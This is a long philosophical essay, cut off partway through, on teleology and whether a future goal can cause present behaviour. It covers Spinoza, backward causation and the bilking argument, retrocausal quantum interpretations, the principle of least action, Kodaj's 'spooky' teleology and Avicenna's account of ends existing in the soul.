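# Intention and disposition accounts of goal-directedness, and whether a future goal can be a cause

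## How can a goal that does not exist yet explain what happens now?

Teleology is the study of goals and purposes, and of explanations that appeal to them. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, meaning "end" or "goal". We often give such explanations, as when we say that bees huddle together to keep warm, a missile turns to hit an aircraft, or a student stays up late to earn a degree. Philosophers have argued since Plato and Aristotle about what, if anything, makes these explanations true. Biologists, engineers and artificial intelligence researchers face the same question because they too describe the things they study as having goals.

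A *goal* is whatever behaviour aims at. Behaviour is *goal-directed* when it happens as it does because of a goal, whether or not it reaches that goal. *Final cause* is Aristotle's term for what something happens for the sake of. An *efficient cause*, by contrast, is a cause in the everyday sense, something that produces or triggers an event.

Suppose a person walks to the kitchen for a glass of water, but the water company has shut off the supply. Suppose also that a seed sprouts, putting down a root and sending up a shoot, and a mouse eats it two days later. The natural explanation of the walk mentions a drink of water, and many people would say in the same spirit that the seed sprouted in order to become a mature plant, even though neither the drink nor the mature plant ever existed.

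The trouble comes from three claims, each of which looks harmless:

- A goal is among the causes of the behaviour directed at it.
- A goal is a state that comes later than that behaviour.
- A cause exists no later than its effect.

The three claims cannot all be true. If the drink causes the walk and comes after it, then a cause comes after its effect. Anyone who keeps two of the claims has to reject the third or interpret it in a way that removes the conflict.

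None of them is easy to drop. The goal seems to make a difference to what happens, since without it the person would have stayed at the desk. Drinking plainly comes after walking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), David Hume defined a cause as the earlier of two events, and Immanuel Kant's followers held that we can know without experience that causes come before their effects. The claim above about their order is a little weaker than Hume's, because it allows a cause and its effect to happen together.

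Goals that are never achieved raise a further problem. Even if a future event can cause a present one, it has to happen at some point, and in the kitchen and seedbed examples it never does. *Final causation* (Pruss 2015) makes the point with an interfering cause. Suppose an activity normally produces a certain result, but this time something prevents it. The activity is no harder to explain than before, even though there is now no result to explain it, so the result was not what explained it.

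Pruss adds a second, more tentative point. Causes are particular things and events, whereas goals are usually kinds. The person at the desk wanted *a* glass of water, and any glass would have done. Had the tap worked, the person would have had one particular drink, but the walk was not directed at that drink rather than another. So even when behaviour succeeds, the event that fulfils the goal is not quite the same thing as the goal.

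### Spinoza's objection

The best-known statement of the worry about the order of cause and effect is in the philosopher Baruch Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677). The appendix to its first part attacks the belief that natural things act, as people do, for the sake of an end. Spinoza wrote that belief in final causes "turns nature completely upside down" because it treats the real cause as an effect and the real effect as a cause.

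Spinoza thought this charge was obvious and gave no argument for it. He moved on to theological objections, such as that a God who acted for an end would have to want something that God lacked. But Pasnau (2001), in *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality*, explains the charge using an example from Spinoza's appendix. A stone falls from a roof and kills a man. The fall causes the death. Someone who explains the fall by its end says that the stone fell in order to kill the man, which makes the death responsible for the fall. Thomas Aquinas had listed and answered a version of this objection four centuries before Spinoza.

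Spinoza himself used the stone to make a different argument. He complained that believers in final causes defend them by appealing to ignorance. If they are told that the stone fell because the wind was blowing while the man happened to be walking past, they ask why the wind was blowing just then and why the man was there. They question each further answer until everyone gives up and takes refuge in the will of God, "the sanctuary of ignorance". This is a fair complaint about a bad argument for purposes in nature, but it does not show that there are none. Nor does it apply to the kitchen example, where we can mention the water without first running out of ordinary causes.

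Spinoza accepted that people act for ends, but he held that an end is nothing more than a desire. In *Ethics* Part 4, *Of Human Bondage, or the Strength of the Emotions*, he took the example of a house. When we call being lived in the final cause of a house, we mean only that someone pictured the comforts of domestic life and so wanted to build one. That desire came before the house and helped to produce it, so it was an efficient cause. People mistake it for something more because they do not know what caused the desire. Oliva, in *Spinoza's critique of final causes*, argues that this passage takes nothing back from Spinoza's earlier attack on final causes. That seems right, because the reversal of cause and effect disappears once a present desire replaces the future state. But this account leaves the seed without a goal, since it has no desires and Spinoza held that nature has no ends of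 its own.

### Which claim to give up

The boldest answer is *backward causation*, the view that the future state itself causes what happens now. Most writers on teleology think this misreads their subject, but Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, holds that within the broadly deterministic framework of modern science, any way of construing teleology essentially involves causes that act from the future. On Poręba's account, we must either take such causes seriously or deeply revise the usual view of concepts. The obvious difficulty is that many processes directed at an end never reach it. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Dániel Kodaj (2023) follows John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan in pointing out that if future ends caused the processes leading to them, every such process would have to reach its end.

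For human action, the usual answer is Spinoza's, without his hostility to other teleological explanations. The drink is in the future, but the intention to get one exists now and causes the action. Alston (1986) called this the dominant interpretation among English-language philosophers at the time. On this reading, "She went to the kitchen to get water" explains the walk by an earlier state of mind, a want, that helped to cause it. The explanation works even if the tap is dry, because she still wanted water. But it relies on the mind's ability to stand in a relation to a state of affairs that does not exist. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, notes that philosophers have puzzled over this ability since the Eleatics in the fifth century BC. The intention account makes the missing drink part of the content of a thought, but leaves unexplained how thoughts come to have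 such contents.

The seed needs a different explanation, unless some mind has plans for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Ernst Mayr gave four reasons in 1988 why talk of goals remains controversial in biology. Such talk can seem to require a special life force, causes acting from the future, or minds where there are none, and the first two make it look incompatible with explanation by mechanisms. Two of these objections apply directly to the two answers just given.

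A present disposition offers a way around both problems. The seed is now in a condition that tends to lead to a mature plant, and this condition exists whether or not a mouse intervenes. Pruss takes roughly this view, holding that the directedness already in an agent explains its activity whether it succeeds or fails, and that a failure needs an extra explanation of what went wrong. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, gives the example of a knife, which can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything. In that case there is no future cutting to affect the present, but the knife still has the capability to cut. Those who like this answer disagree about what the disposition is. Some identify it with machinery that corrects its own errors, while others regard it as a basic property that no description of machinery can replace. McShea and colleagues look outside the thing, to a larger field that surrounds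 and steers it, such as the chemical gradient that guides cells in an embryo.

Past outcomes of the same kind can also explain what happens now, in place of the future one. This seed sprouts as it does because, in earlier generations, sprouting led to mature plants, and mature plants left more seeds that sprouted. Larry Wright analyzed functions in a similar way in the 1970s, arguing that a thing with a function is there because of what it does, and that what it does is a result of its being there. The explanation holds even if this seed never matures, since the relevant successes belong to its ancestors. But it also implies, oddly, that two seeds exactly alike today could differ in whether they have a goal, if only one of them had the right ancestors.

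Finally, one can hold that goals explain actions without causing them. Barry (2009) defines *causalism* as the thesis that explanations of intentional action are both causal and teleological, and *non-causalism* as the thesis that they are teleological but not causal. Scott Sehon is a leading non-causalist. According to a review of *Free Will and Action Explanation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that an explanation by goals supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if the only water had been in the garden, then, other things being equal, the person would have gone there. Sehon denies that this pattern reduces to a causal one. If goals are not causes, the question of when the cause occurs does not arise. Causalists will reply that it would be a remarkable coincidence if people regularly did what their goals required, yet nothing about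 those goals, or about having them, made people do it.

Several of these answers can be true of the same behaviour. The person in the kitchen has an intention, which disposes them to try the bathroom tap next, and natural selection helped produce animals that look for water when thirsty. So finding an intention, a disposition or a history is not enough. The disagreement is over which of them gives the behaviour a goal, and that goal rather than another.

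### Where a goal comes from

A thing gets an *external purpose* from whoever made it or uses it. The model is the divine craftsman of Plato's *Timaeus*, who shapes the world after an eternal pattern of the good. James Lennox, whom Hubert cites, points out that the purpose is external in two ways, since the agent pursuing the goal is distinct from the object and the value is the agent's, not the object's. An *immanent end*, by contrast, belongs to a thing by its own nature or organisation, as Aristotle thought an organism's development does. Kodaj counts directedness as intrinsic if it, or the capacity for it, is part of the thing's nature, even if something else put it there. By this test, a television set's directedness is not intrinsic, but a plant's might be, even if God had created the plant.

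According to an *intention account*, behaviour has a goal only because some mind represents the goal and pursues it. The mind may be the agent's own, as in the kitchen, or a designer's, in which case a thermostat's goal is the goal of the people who built or set it. On this account, seeds have goals only if someone intends them to grow.

On a *disposition account*, a system's goal depends on how it tends to behave, whether or not any mind represents that goal. The two accounts differ most clearly over machines that go wrong. Tugby describes a case from Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Engineers build a complex weapon that turns out to be disposed to kill unintended targets, adjusting its behaviour as needed to do so. On an intention account, the weapon is failing at the goal its designers gave it, whereas on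 a disposition account it is pursuing a different goal effectively.

### Reaching, maintaining and going further

The goals discussed so far, such as the drink and the mature plant, are states to reach. A homing missile also has a goal of this kind, which is achieved once it destroys its target. Tugby observes that a thermostat instead has a state to maintain, a certain room temperature, so its goal is never completed. The human body similarly keeps its internal temperature near 37 degrees Celsius in hot and cold weather.

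When the goal is to maintain a state, that state may already exist. A room may already be at the right temperature, so that only its staying there, or returning there after someone opens a window, lies in the future. The puzzle remains, because the heater comes on when the room is too cold, and the goal state is absent then.

Other behaviour aims to increase or decrease a quantity, with no end point. Pruss gives the example of an athlete trying to run as fast as possible. The athlete is not trying to reach a particular speed, since a higher speed would always fit the aim better.

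The athlete's goal could still be described in terms of targets if there were infinitely many of them, one for each possible time over the distance. Pruss considers this idea for the video game Tetris, where a player would aim at one point, two points, three, and so on without limit. Every game would then end in finitely many successes and infinitely many failures. Pruss came to think this less absurd than it sounds, because record-breakers do feel a slight regret at not having gone further, and the higher targets might matter less and less. Learning is harder to describe this way, because someone who just wants to learn more about a new subject does not yet know what its questions are, and so cannot be aiming to answer each of them.

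Pruss offers a formal replacement for the idea of an end. It consists of a set *O* of possible outcomes, a partial ordering ≤ on *O*, and a subset *S* of outcomes that count as success. Here *x* ≤ *y* means the agent pursues *y* at least as much as *x*, and if *x* is in *S* and *x* ≤ *y*, then *y* must be in *S* too. For a runner who would be content with any mile under four minutes but wants to go as fast as possible, *O* contains the possible times, faster times rank higher, and *S* contains every time below four minutes. An ordinary target is the simple case in which all successes rank equally, and so do all failures. Because people can pursue things that turn out not to exist, Pruss adds that action follows the agent's *conception* of such a structure, which may not match any real one.

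A goal that has a direction but no end point is especially difficult for the view that a future event causes present behavior. A runner who keeps trying to get faster will finish in some particular time, and that finish is a real future event. But the runner was trying to beat that time too, so the finish is not the goal.

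## Could the future event itself be a cause?

A goal would explain behaviour most literally if the future event caused that behaviour. Philosophers and physicists have argued, more convincingly than most people expect, that some causes could come after their effects. The case that goals could be causes of this kind is much weaker.

### The dancing chief

In 1954 two British philosophers, Michael Dummett and Antony Flew, argued over whether an effect could come before its cause. Flew thought the idea contradicted itself, and Dummett defended it. Ten years later, in *Bringing about the Past*, Dummett imagined a tribe whose young men must prove their courage on a lion hunt. They spend two days travelling there, two hunting and two coming home. Observers who went with them then tell the chief whether they were brave. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the two after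 the hunt has ended.

Dummett pointed out that the argument for telling the chief to stop dancing has the same form as a well-known bad argument for ignoring air raids. The argument against dancing is that if the men were brave, he need not go on, and if they were not, dancing will not help. The argument against taking shelter is that if a bomb will kill you tonight, shelter is useless, and if it will not, shelter is unnecessary. This overlooks the possibility that you will survive *because* you took shelter. The chief can likewise reply that the men may have been brave because he danced.

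He is claiming that a later event can help to make the past what it was, not that it can change the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on backward causation draws this distinction and treats changing the past as impossible. Ordinary causes work the same way. Someone who takes shelter helps to make the future what it will be, but does not change it.

Backward causation requires *eternalism*, the view that past, present and future events all exist, each at its own time, because something that does not exist cannot cause anything. If only the present exists, or only the past and present, then the dance does not yet exist when the men face the lions, so it cannot make them brave. Eternalism does not imply that the chief is forced to dance. Even if it is true today that he will dance tomorrow, it is true because of the decision he will make.

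We also need a way to tell a cause from its effect without relying on which came first. Poręba adapts one from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causes by asking what would have happened without them. For a later event to cause an earlier one, three things must hold. The earlier event would not have happened without the later one, the later one could have happened without the earlier one, and no forward chain of causes connects them. The third condition rules out cases like a gunshot. If the gun had not fired, then nobody had pulled the trigger, but the shot did not cause the pull, because the pull caused the shot. In the chief's case, the men would not have been brave if he had not danced, but he might have danced even if they had been cowards.

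Lewis's usual method for judging such claims keeps everything before the dance the same, including the men's bravery. On this method, the claim that they would not have been brave without the dance is automatically false. This is a reason to look for another method, because whether the chief's dance works should not depend on a rule for evaluating sentences.

### The bilking argument

To bilk someone is to cheat them of something. The philosopher Max Black put forward the *bilking argument* in 1956, and it tries to cheat an effect of its supposed later cause:

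1. Suppose that events of type A cause earlier events of type B.
2. Wait to see whether B happens.
3. If B happens, prevent A. If B does not happen, bring A about.
4. If this works, B occurs without A and A occurs without B, so A was not the cause of B.

Suppose the observers in the chief's case hurry home and report that the men were cowards, and we challenge the chief to dance anyway. He might dance, and the report might turn out to be true. If this happens regularly, dancing has nothing to do with bravery. Or, every time he dances, the observers might turn out to have lied or made a mistake, in which case we can't use their reports to find out what happened. Or he might try to dance and fail because his leg cramps or he trips. If that happens only after hunts on which the men were cowards, dancing is not simply up to him, and it is more natural to think that cowardice on the hunt prevents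 the dance than that the dance prevents cowardice.

Dummett concluded that the argument does not rule out backward causation in general. It shows only that the chief cannot hold three beliefs together, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retrocausality in Quantum Mechanics* (2019) states in general form:

- The dance and the men's bravery tend to go together.
- The chief is able to dance if he chooses.
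- He can find out whether the men were brave independently of whether he intends to dance.

If he has no independent way of finding out, he cannot carry out step 2 and the argument fails. We are always in this position with ordinary causes. A person deciding whether to take shelter cannot first find out whether they will survive the night and then do the opposite of what would explain it. Bilking seems a special problem for backward causes only because we can usually learn about the past before we act, but not about the future.

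Two other replies are weaker. One is that preventing A shows only that A did not cause B on that occasion, so A might still cause B whenever nobody interferes. This is consistent, but if B occurs just as often when experimenters prevent A, we have no reason to think that A ever causes B. The other is that every attempt to prevent A would fail. This is also consistent, but it would require an endless run of unexplained accidents, such as experimenters getting cramps or tripping.

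The philosopher Huw Price proposed a more interesting way out in the 1990s, which is that perhaps we can find out about the earlier event only by disturbing it. If the men behaved differently when observers were present, a report of cowardice would be no evidence about unobserved hunts, which are the ones the dance is supposed to influence. Bilking is still a good test where we can observe the earlier event without disturbing it and control the later one, so Ask Philosopher's *Bringing about the past* (2014) goes too far in claiming that experiment can neither prove nor disprove backward causation. Price's suggestion matters because quantum mechanics may be a case in which we can never meet both conditions.

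### Retrocausal interpretations of quantum mechanics

Physicists can prepare pairs of particles whose measured properties match in a puzzling way. The particles travel to two distant devices. At each device, an experimenter chooses a setting, which determines the property measured, and records an outcome, 0 or 1. With suitable preparation, the outcomes agree whenever the two settings are the same, although each experimenter's own results look random.

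The natural explanation is that the particles left the source with matching properties. But in 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that, given some plausible assumptions, no explanation of this kind can reproduce everything quantum mechanics predicts when the experimenters have more settings to choose from. Experiments have since confirmed these predictions. Many people conclude that what happens at one device affects what happens at the other, however far apart they are, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

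One of Bell's assumptions is that the particles' hidden properties, written λ, do not depend on the setting α that an experimenter will choose later, so P(λ | α) = P(λ). *Retrocausal* interpretations of quantum mechanics reject this and hold that the choice of setting influences λ at an earlier time. The influence runs back along the path of one particle to the source and then forward along the path of the other, so no influence has to pass directly between the devices. The French physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard suggested this zigzag in 1947, but his supervisor, Louis de Broglie, forbade him to publish it until 1953. Bilking does not threaten the proposal, because nobody can measure λ without disturbing it.

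Retrocausal interpretations also draw support from a symmetry in physics. The basic laws work equally well in both directions of time, provided that one also swaps particles for antiparticles and left for right, which raises the question of why influence should run only forward. Price (2010), in *Does Time-Symmetry Imply Retrocausality?*, considers the objection that classical physics is completely symmetric in time but shows no sign of backward causes. Price answers that the quantum case is different. If a photon's polarisation is real and photons enter and leave an experiment one at a time, then a fully time-symmetric account has to let later measurement settings influence earlier properties. One can accept this argument and still reject backward causation by giving up the demand for full time symmetry.

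The main objection is that no experimenter can use these influences to send a message to the past. In 2015 the physicists Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens argued that any causal explanation of Bell's correlations needs fine-tuning to hide its influences in this way. Similarly, a contraceptive pill might raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. The two effects could cancel exactly, but we would think that a remarkable coincidence. Defenders reply that in the quantum case the cancellation might not be a coincidence, because the laws might guarantee it. *Another Triumph of Locality* (2026) criticizes retrocausality as an ad hoc addition to quantum theory with no physical mechanism.

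It is also unclear how many of these theories involve backward causes. *Is There Really "Retrocausation" in Time-Symmetric Approaches to Quantum Mechanics?* (Kastner 2016) argues that certain time-symmetric theories describe a static pattern of events, in which no event causes another in either direction. *Forward-Time Equivalent of a "Retrocausal" Diffusion Hidden Variable Model for Quantum Mechanics* (DeWitt and Feintzeig 2025) examines a model that its inventors had offered as retrocausal, whose equations include a condition at a future time. It presents an equivalent version that runs only forwards. A model can therefore include a future condition in its equations without involving backward causation.

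Retrocausal models have nevertheless been gaining popularity, according to *Indefinite Quantum Causality* (2026). They appeal partly because they offer hope of a more classical picture of the world, in which an object's properties do not depend on irrelevant details of how someone measures it. The paper argues that they cannot provide this picture, because any underlying model that predicts quantum experiments better than quantum mechanics does must still let such details matter, even if it allows causes in the future.

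Price, for many years the best-known philosophical defender of retrocausality, now has a different explanation of the correlations. In *Taming Entanglement*, Price and Wharton (2025) illustrate it with an urn full of tiles. Each tile records one run of a simplified experiment as five binary digits: the initial state C, the settings a and b, and the outcomes A and B. When the settings are the same, the outcomes match if C = 0 and differ if C = 1. Everything else is random. In the urn as a whole, A and B are uncorrelated. But if we keep only the tiles with C = 0, the outcomes match whenever the settings do.

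Throwing away the other tiles after drawing them would be ordinary selection bias. In a real experiment, the physicist selects in advance by preparing only the state C = 0. Then, if A had come out differently on a run with equal settings, B would have too. Price (2026), in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, makes the same case for the correlations that Bell studied. If a device chooses at random among four standard initial states, the correlations disappear from the combined results but appear in the results for each state.

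This explanation does not mention an influence from the future, since the selection takes place at the start. But it does not rule one out, because it does not address how the initial state is connected to the outcomes. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) asks whether the selection involves a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes. If the initial state were a collider for the measurements, its causes would lie in its future. The authors find colliders in every arrangement of the experiment in a time-symmetric picture, but they accept that orthodox quantum mechanics does without them.

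The debate remains open. Physicists still treat the absence of backward causes as an explicit assumption rather than a truth of logic. For instance, *Gisin's Argument and the Limits of Causal Explanations in Relativistic Spacetime* (2026) lists among its premises that no variable has a cause in its future. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on backward causation, revised in October 2025, finds no empirical evidence favoring any of the retrocausal interpretations over their rivals.

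### Would future causes help with goals?

Even if one of these interpretations is correct, it does not follow that a drink of water causes the walk to the kitchen.

Unreached goals are still the main obstacle, because they leave no future event to be the cause. Kodaj gives the example of a foetus that dies in an accident at three months. Its development was directed at a healthy baby as much as any other foetus's, but there was never a future baby to cause that development.

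The walk to a working tap and the walk to a dry one are exactly alike until the person turns the tap. Whatever explains the failed walk, such as thirst and a belief about where the water is, is also present in the successful one and is enough to get the person to the kitchen. It therefore doesn't help to reply that the future drink causes the walk when the tap works and something else causes it when the tap is dry, because the drink isn't needed to explain either walk.

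Kodaj considers another way to save the view, which is to say that the cause is a *possible* event. On this version, the foetus develops because a healthy baby exists in a similar possible world where the accident does not happen. It is very hard to see how something that never happens in the actual world could affect something that does. Even if it could, the foetus's directedness would depend on what happens in another world, whereas it seems to be a fact about the foetus itself.

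The best reply to the bilking argument also does not apply to goals. It works only if we cannot observe the earlier event without disturbing it, but we can easily watch a seed sprout. Suppose a gardener films a thousand seeds as they sprout, then tosses a coin for each seedling and pulls it up if the coin lands tails. If mature plants helped to cause sprouting, the seeds later spared should have sprouted differently from those later pulled up. Nobody expects to see this on the film. Researchers who measure plants or patients before randomly assigning them to groups assume that any difference between the groups in those measurements is due to chance.

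Physics does not single out goals. In a retrocausal interpretation, the relevant later event is something like the setting of a measuring device, and it has its effect whether or not anything was aiming at it. If a seed's future does act on its present, then when a mouse later eats the plant, we have as much reason to say that being eaten caused the seed to sprout as we have to say that maturity caused it in a seed that survives. Yet the seed did not sprout in order to feed a mouse. To say which future event was the goal, we would need some further fact about the seed, and that fact might well explain the sprouting without any influence from the future.

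### Poręba's case for the future

Poręba accepts that an unachieved purpose cannot cause the action that aimed at it, and rejects Dummett's picture, in which the cause is an everyday event such as a dance. Poręba instead bases the case for future causes on the nature of concepts.

A biologist who says that the heart beats in order to circulate blood may mean only that the heart is organised *as if* someone had designed it for that purpose. This "as if" makes sense only if there are real purposes to compare it with. Our model of a real purpose is human action, and human purposes involve concepts. For example, a person must have some concept of water to set out to get a glass of it.

 

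For Poręba, whether a person has a concept now depends partly on what they do later. Someone who answers "12" when asked for 5 + 7 has a disposition to give that answer. But drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Poręba argues that this disposition is compatible with any later behaviour, including answers that have nothing to do with adding. If everything has a cause that determines it, as determinism holds, and a person's past does not determine which concept they have, then the determining cause must lie in the future.

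On this view, the cause is the probabilities of various future outcomes, rather than a future event. Poręba compares a failed purpose to the horizon. The curvature of the Earth and the behaviour of light make us see a line where the sea meets the sky, though no such line exists. In the same way, other features of the future might give someone the idea of a goal that never comes about. Poręba draws a possible mechanism from the physicist John Cramer's *transactional interpretation* of quantum mechanics, in which waves travelling forwards in time from a source meet waves travelling backwards from whatever will absorb them. Perhaps something similar happens in the brain when a person comes to see an insect as a hornet and not a wasp.

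The argument is weak where it moves from dependence to causation. A shot counts as the first shot of a war only if a war follows, but the later battles do not cause anyone to fire it. They affect only how we may describe it. Similarly, which concept a person has now might depend on what they do later without being caused by it. Poręba allows for this with a second option, on which a concept belongs to a whole stretch of a person's life, including some of its future, and does not have to be fully present at any one moment. That option needs no backward causation, so the argument does not by itself show that future events can be causes.

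It also relies on Wittgenstein's argument without defending it, and there is no evidence that brains settle on concepts by the mechanism Poręba describes. Even if they did, we would still not know which features of the future make a walk a search for water rather than something else.

### The principle of least action

Some laws of physics appear to refer to where a process will end. Poręba cites Fermat's principle, which states that light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. A ray that enters water bends at the surface, and how much it bends depends on how fast light travels in the water, which the ray has not yet crossed. Poręba thinks this is mysterious unless the future somehow affects what happens at the surface. But Christiaan Huygens's wave theory explains the bending without any influence from the future. When a wave reaches the water at an angle, the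 side that enters first slows down first, and this turns the wave. Poręba regards this explanation as only a way of picturing the process, but it gives the correct angle from what happens at the surface.

The *principle of least action* does for moving bodies what Fermat's principle does for light. For any path that a body might take between two times, we subtract its potential energy V from its kinetic energy T at each moment and add up the results over the whole journey. The total is the *action*:

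S = ∫(T − V) dt

The principle compares paths that start at the same place and time and finish at the same place and time. In simple cases, the body takes the path with the least action.

Suppose that someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it at the same height 1 second later. Take the strength of gravity as g = 10 metres per second squared. We can try out paths of the form

y = a·t(1 − t),

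where y is the height above the hand in metres, t is the time in seconds, and a is a number that we can vary. Every such path begins and ends at the hand. The ball's speed at time t is a(1 − 2t), so

T = ½a²(1 − 2t)² and V = 10a·t(1 − t).

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the integral of (1 − 2t)² is 1/3 and the integral of t(1 − t) is 1/6. The action is therefore

S = a²/6 − 10a/6 = (a² − 10a)/6.

| a | Starting speed (m/s) | Greatest height (m) | Action (joule-seconds) |
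|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | −4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | −4.17 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.50 | −4.00 |

The ball takes the path with a = 5, which has the lowest value. It can look as though the ball compared complete paths and chose the one with the lowest value.

Newton's law of motion gives the same path without comparing any journeys. At each moment, gravity reduces the ball's upward velocity at a rate of 10 metres per second squared. A ball that leaves the hand at speed v is therefore at height vt − 5t² after t seconds. It returns to the hand after 1 second only if v = 5, which makes its height 5t − 5t², or 5t(1 − t).

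The agreement is no accident, and it extends beyond the paths in the table. Take any other path with the same ends and call its distance from the real path η(t), so that η is zero at the start and finish. Integrating by parts gives the difference in action between the two:

ΔS = −∫(y″ + 10)η dt + ½∫(η′)² dt

Here y″ is the ball's acceleration on the real path and η′ is the rate at which η changes. The first integral is zero for every choice of η exactly when y″ = −10 at all times, which is Newton's law. The remaining term is never negative, so every rival path has at least as much action. For a ball under gravity, saying that the whole path has the least action is equivalent to saying that the ball obeys Newton's law at each moment.

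We also supplied the end point ourselves, by stipulating that the ball returns after 1 second. A ball that leaves the hand at 6 metres per second returns after 1.2 seconds, and we have to put in that time to get its path from the principle. We can choose any point on the path after the start as the end. For example, the principle still holds if we end the 1-second flight at its top, after half a second. If an end point gave the ball a goal, the ball would have a different goal for every moment of its flight.

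Finally, the action only has to be *stationary*, which means that a tiny change to the path leaves the action the same to a first approximation. It does not have to be as small as possible. For example, suppose a 1 kg weight on a spring takes 2 seconds to bob down and up again. If we follow it for 1.5 seconds, some nearby paths with the same ends have less action than the real one. A path that strays by up to 10 centimetres can have about 0.02 joule-seconds less. So we cannot say in general that bodies try to keep their action down.

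Some physicists take the fixed end point more seriously. In Ken Wharton's models, a later measurement constrains what happens before it, just as the initial preparation constrains what happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on retrocausality calls this an "all-at-once" approach. But the end point in these models is whatever measurement takes place, so they don't help distinguish a goal from any other later event.

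### Laws that could not do without an end

In *What Would Teleological Causation Be?* (2006), Hawthorne and Nolan asked what a law would have to be like for its mention of an end to be more than a convenient way of calculating. They took Aristotle's idea that a rock falls because it seeks its natural place at the centre of the Earth, and tried to state it in the style of a least-action principle.

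As Kodaj sets out Hawthorne and Nolan's proposal, at any time *t* the rock moves so that, for some period after *t*, it approaches its end, the centre, faster than it would on any other path open to it. A rock above a bucket therefore falls in, because moving sideways would bring it no closer to the centre for the moment. The proposal is limited to a short period because a law that the rock takes whichever path gets it to the centre soonest would make it swerve around the bucket, which rocks do not do.

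Such a law would be irreducibly teleological only if it were basic. If a force acting on the rock at each moment explained this motion, the explanation would not have to mention the end, as with the ball. The law would also apply to a rock that never arrives. A rock in a bucket still has the centre of the Earth as its end, and the law, rather than a future arrival, explains its motion. In this respect the proposal does better than backward causation.

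Kodaj objects that a thing could obey this law without having the end that the law mentions. Kodaj's example is a Moon Stone that jumps 99.9 per cent of the way to the Moon every five seconds, or all of the way once it is within a kilometre. Between jumps it falls towards the centre of the Earth, as the law requires. Starting from the Earth, it is within about 400 kilometres of the Moon after one jump and 400 metres after two, and the third jump lands it there. For nearly all of those fifteen seconds it behaves like a rock that seeks the centre of the Earth, yet its goal, if it has one, is plainly the Moon.

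Kodaj also has a less far-fetched objection than the Moon Stone. Most goals are not places, and the fastest way to reach them is often not the best. A general may delay a campaign to win more decisively. A foetus does not become a healthy baby as quickly as its chemistry allows. In such cases, it is unclear what moving towards the goal at the greatest speed would mean.

Kodaj also considers an idea from the philosopher Mark Bedau's work on biological functions. On this account, the heart beats in order to circulate blood if it beats because beating helps to circulate blood *and* circulating blood is good for the organism. If goodness were a basic feature of the world that helped make things happen, this would be a very strong kind of teleology. But not every goal is good. Someone might decide, for no particular reason, to count the blades of grass in a garden.

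Kodaj's own definition leaves out both speed and goodness. It starts from a rat in a maze with food at the centre. The rat's behaviour is *plastic*, because it finds the food from many different starting points, and *persistent*, because it finds another way if someone blocks its path. Kodaj then defines what the paper calls "spooky" teleology. A thing has it with respect to a goal G if:

- it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G; and
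- this disposition does not reduce to the properties of its parts or of other things.

The second condition makes the teleology spooky. Most physicalists, who hold that everything is ultimately physical, think the rat's disposition is the combined result of its nerves, muscles and surroundings. In the most extreme case, the disposition would not reduce even to other properties of the rat. It would still involve many separate tendencies, such as to turn left from one entrance and to climb over a hurdle at another, united only by the fact that each leads to the food. Kodaj concludes that the goal would then be part of what the disposition *is*, and in that sense would help to explain what the rat does.

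This involves no backward causation, because the rat has the disposition now, whether or not it ever gets to the food. The goal enters the explanation by making this a disposition to get to the food rather than to something else, much as an address makes a letter one to a particular person. A definition in terms of reaching G works less well for goals that nothing could reach.

Evidence for a law like Hawthorne and Nolan's would have to count against any law that does not mention the end. Suppose that two rocks had the same make-up, position and velocity and were subject to the same forces, but had different natural places, and that each reliably set off towards its own. No law about present forces could predict that. We have never seen this happen, and the particular law that Hawthorne and Nolan wrote down is false. As Kodaj notes, a stone released at the International Space Station goes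 into orbit alongside the station instead of heading for the centre of the Earth as fast as it can.

To support spooky teleology, we would need to find that an animal's parts do not account for what it does. For example, a scientist might use everything about a rat's nerves and muscles, the maze and the smell of food in the air to predict the rat's route, and repeatedly get it wrong, while the prediction that the rat would reach the food kept coming true. Kodaj proposes starting more modestly, by showing that attempts by McShea and others to reduce goal-directedness in biology fail. But a failed reduction may only mean that nobody has found the right mechanism yet.

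Kodaj is more hopeful because philosophers have offered many arguments that organisms, minds or societies have properties that do not reduce to those of their parts. These arguments would need experimental support to show that goals independently affect how things move. Plastic and persistent behaviour does not provide that support. A homing missile, for example, reaches its target from many starting points and corrects its course when the target turns, but its engineers can trace every correction to a sensor, a circuit and a fin.

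## Goals present as intentions in a mind

One of the oldest answers to the puzzle about goals is that a goal is already present as a thought in someone's mind. The missile's engineers, for example, had its target in mind before they built it. The hit lies in the future and may never happen, but the thought of it already exists, and thoughts make people act.

### Ends that exist in the soul

The Persian philosopher Avicenna gave this answer its classic form in the eleventh century, in reply to the objection that an end cannot be a prior cause because it is the effect of all the other causes. Avicenna argued that an end can exist in two ways, in reality and in the soul, and that it is a cause only as it exists in the soul. If you cross town to meet a friend, the meeting exists in your mind before it takes place, and there it can start you walking. In this sense, Avicenna said, an end causes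 its own coming into existence.

Two centuries later, Thomas Aquinas made the point more briefly, writing in *Quaestio 1* of the second part of the *Summa theologiae* that the end comes last in execution but first in the agent's intention, and that this is how it is a cause.

Pasnau's essay in *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality* points out that such remarks can mean two different things:

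- The thought is the cause. Meeting your friend causes nothing beforehand, but your thought of it makes you walk. Pasnau calls this the *concessive* approach, because it concedes that the end itself is not a cause.
- The end itself is the cause, and being thought of is what allows it to act.

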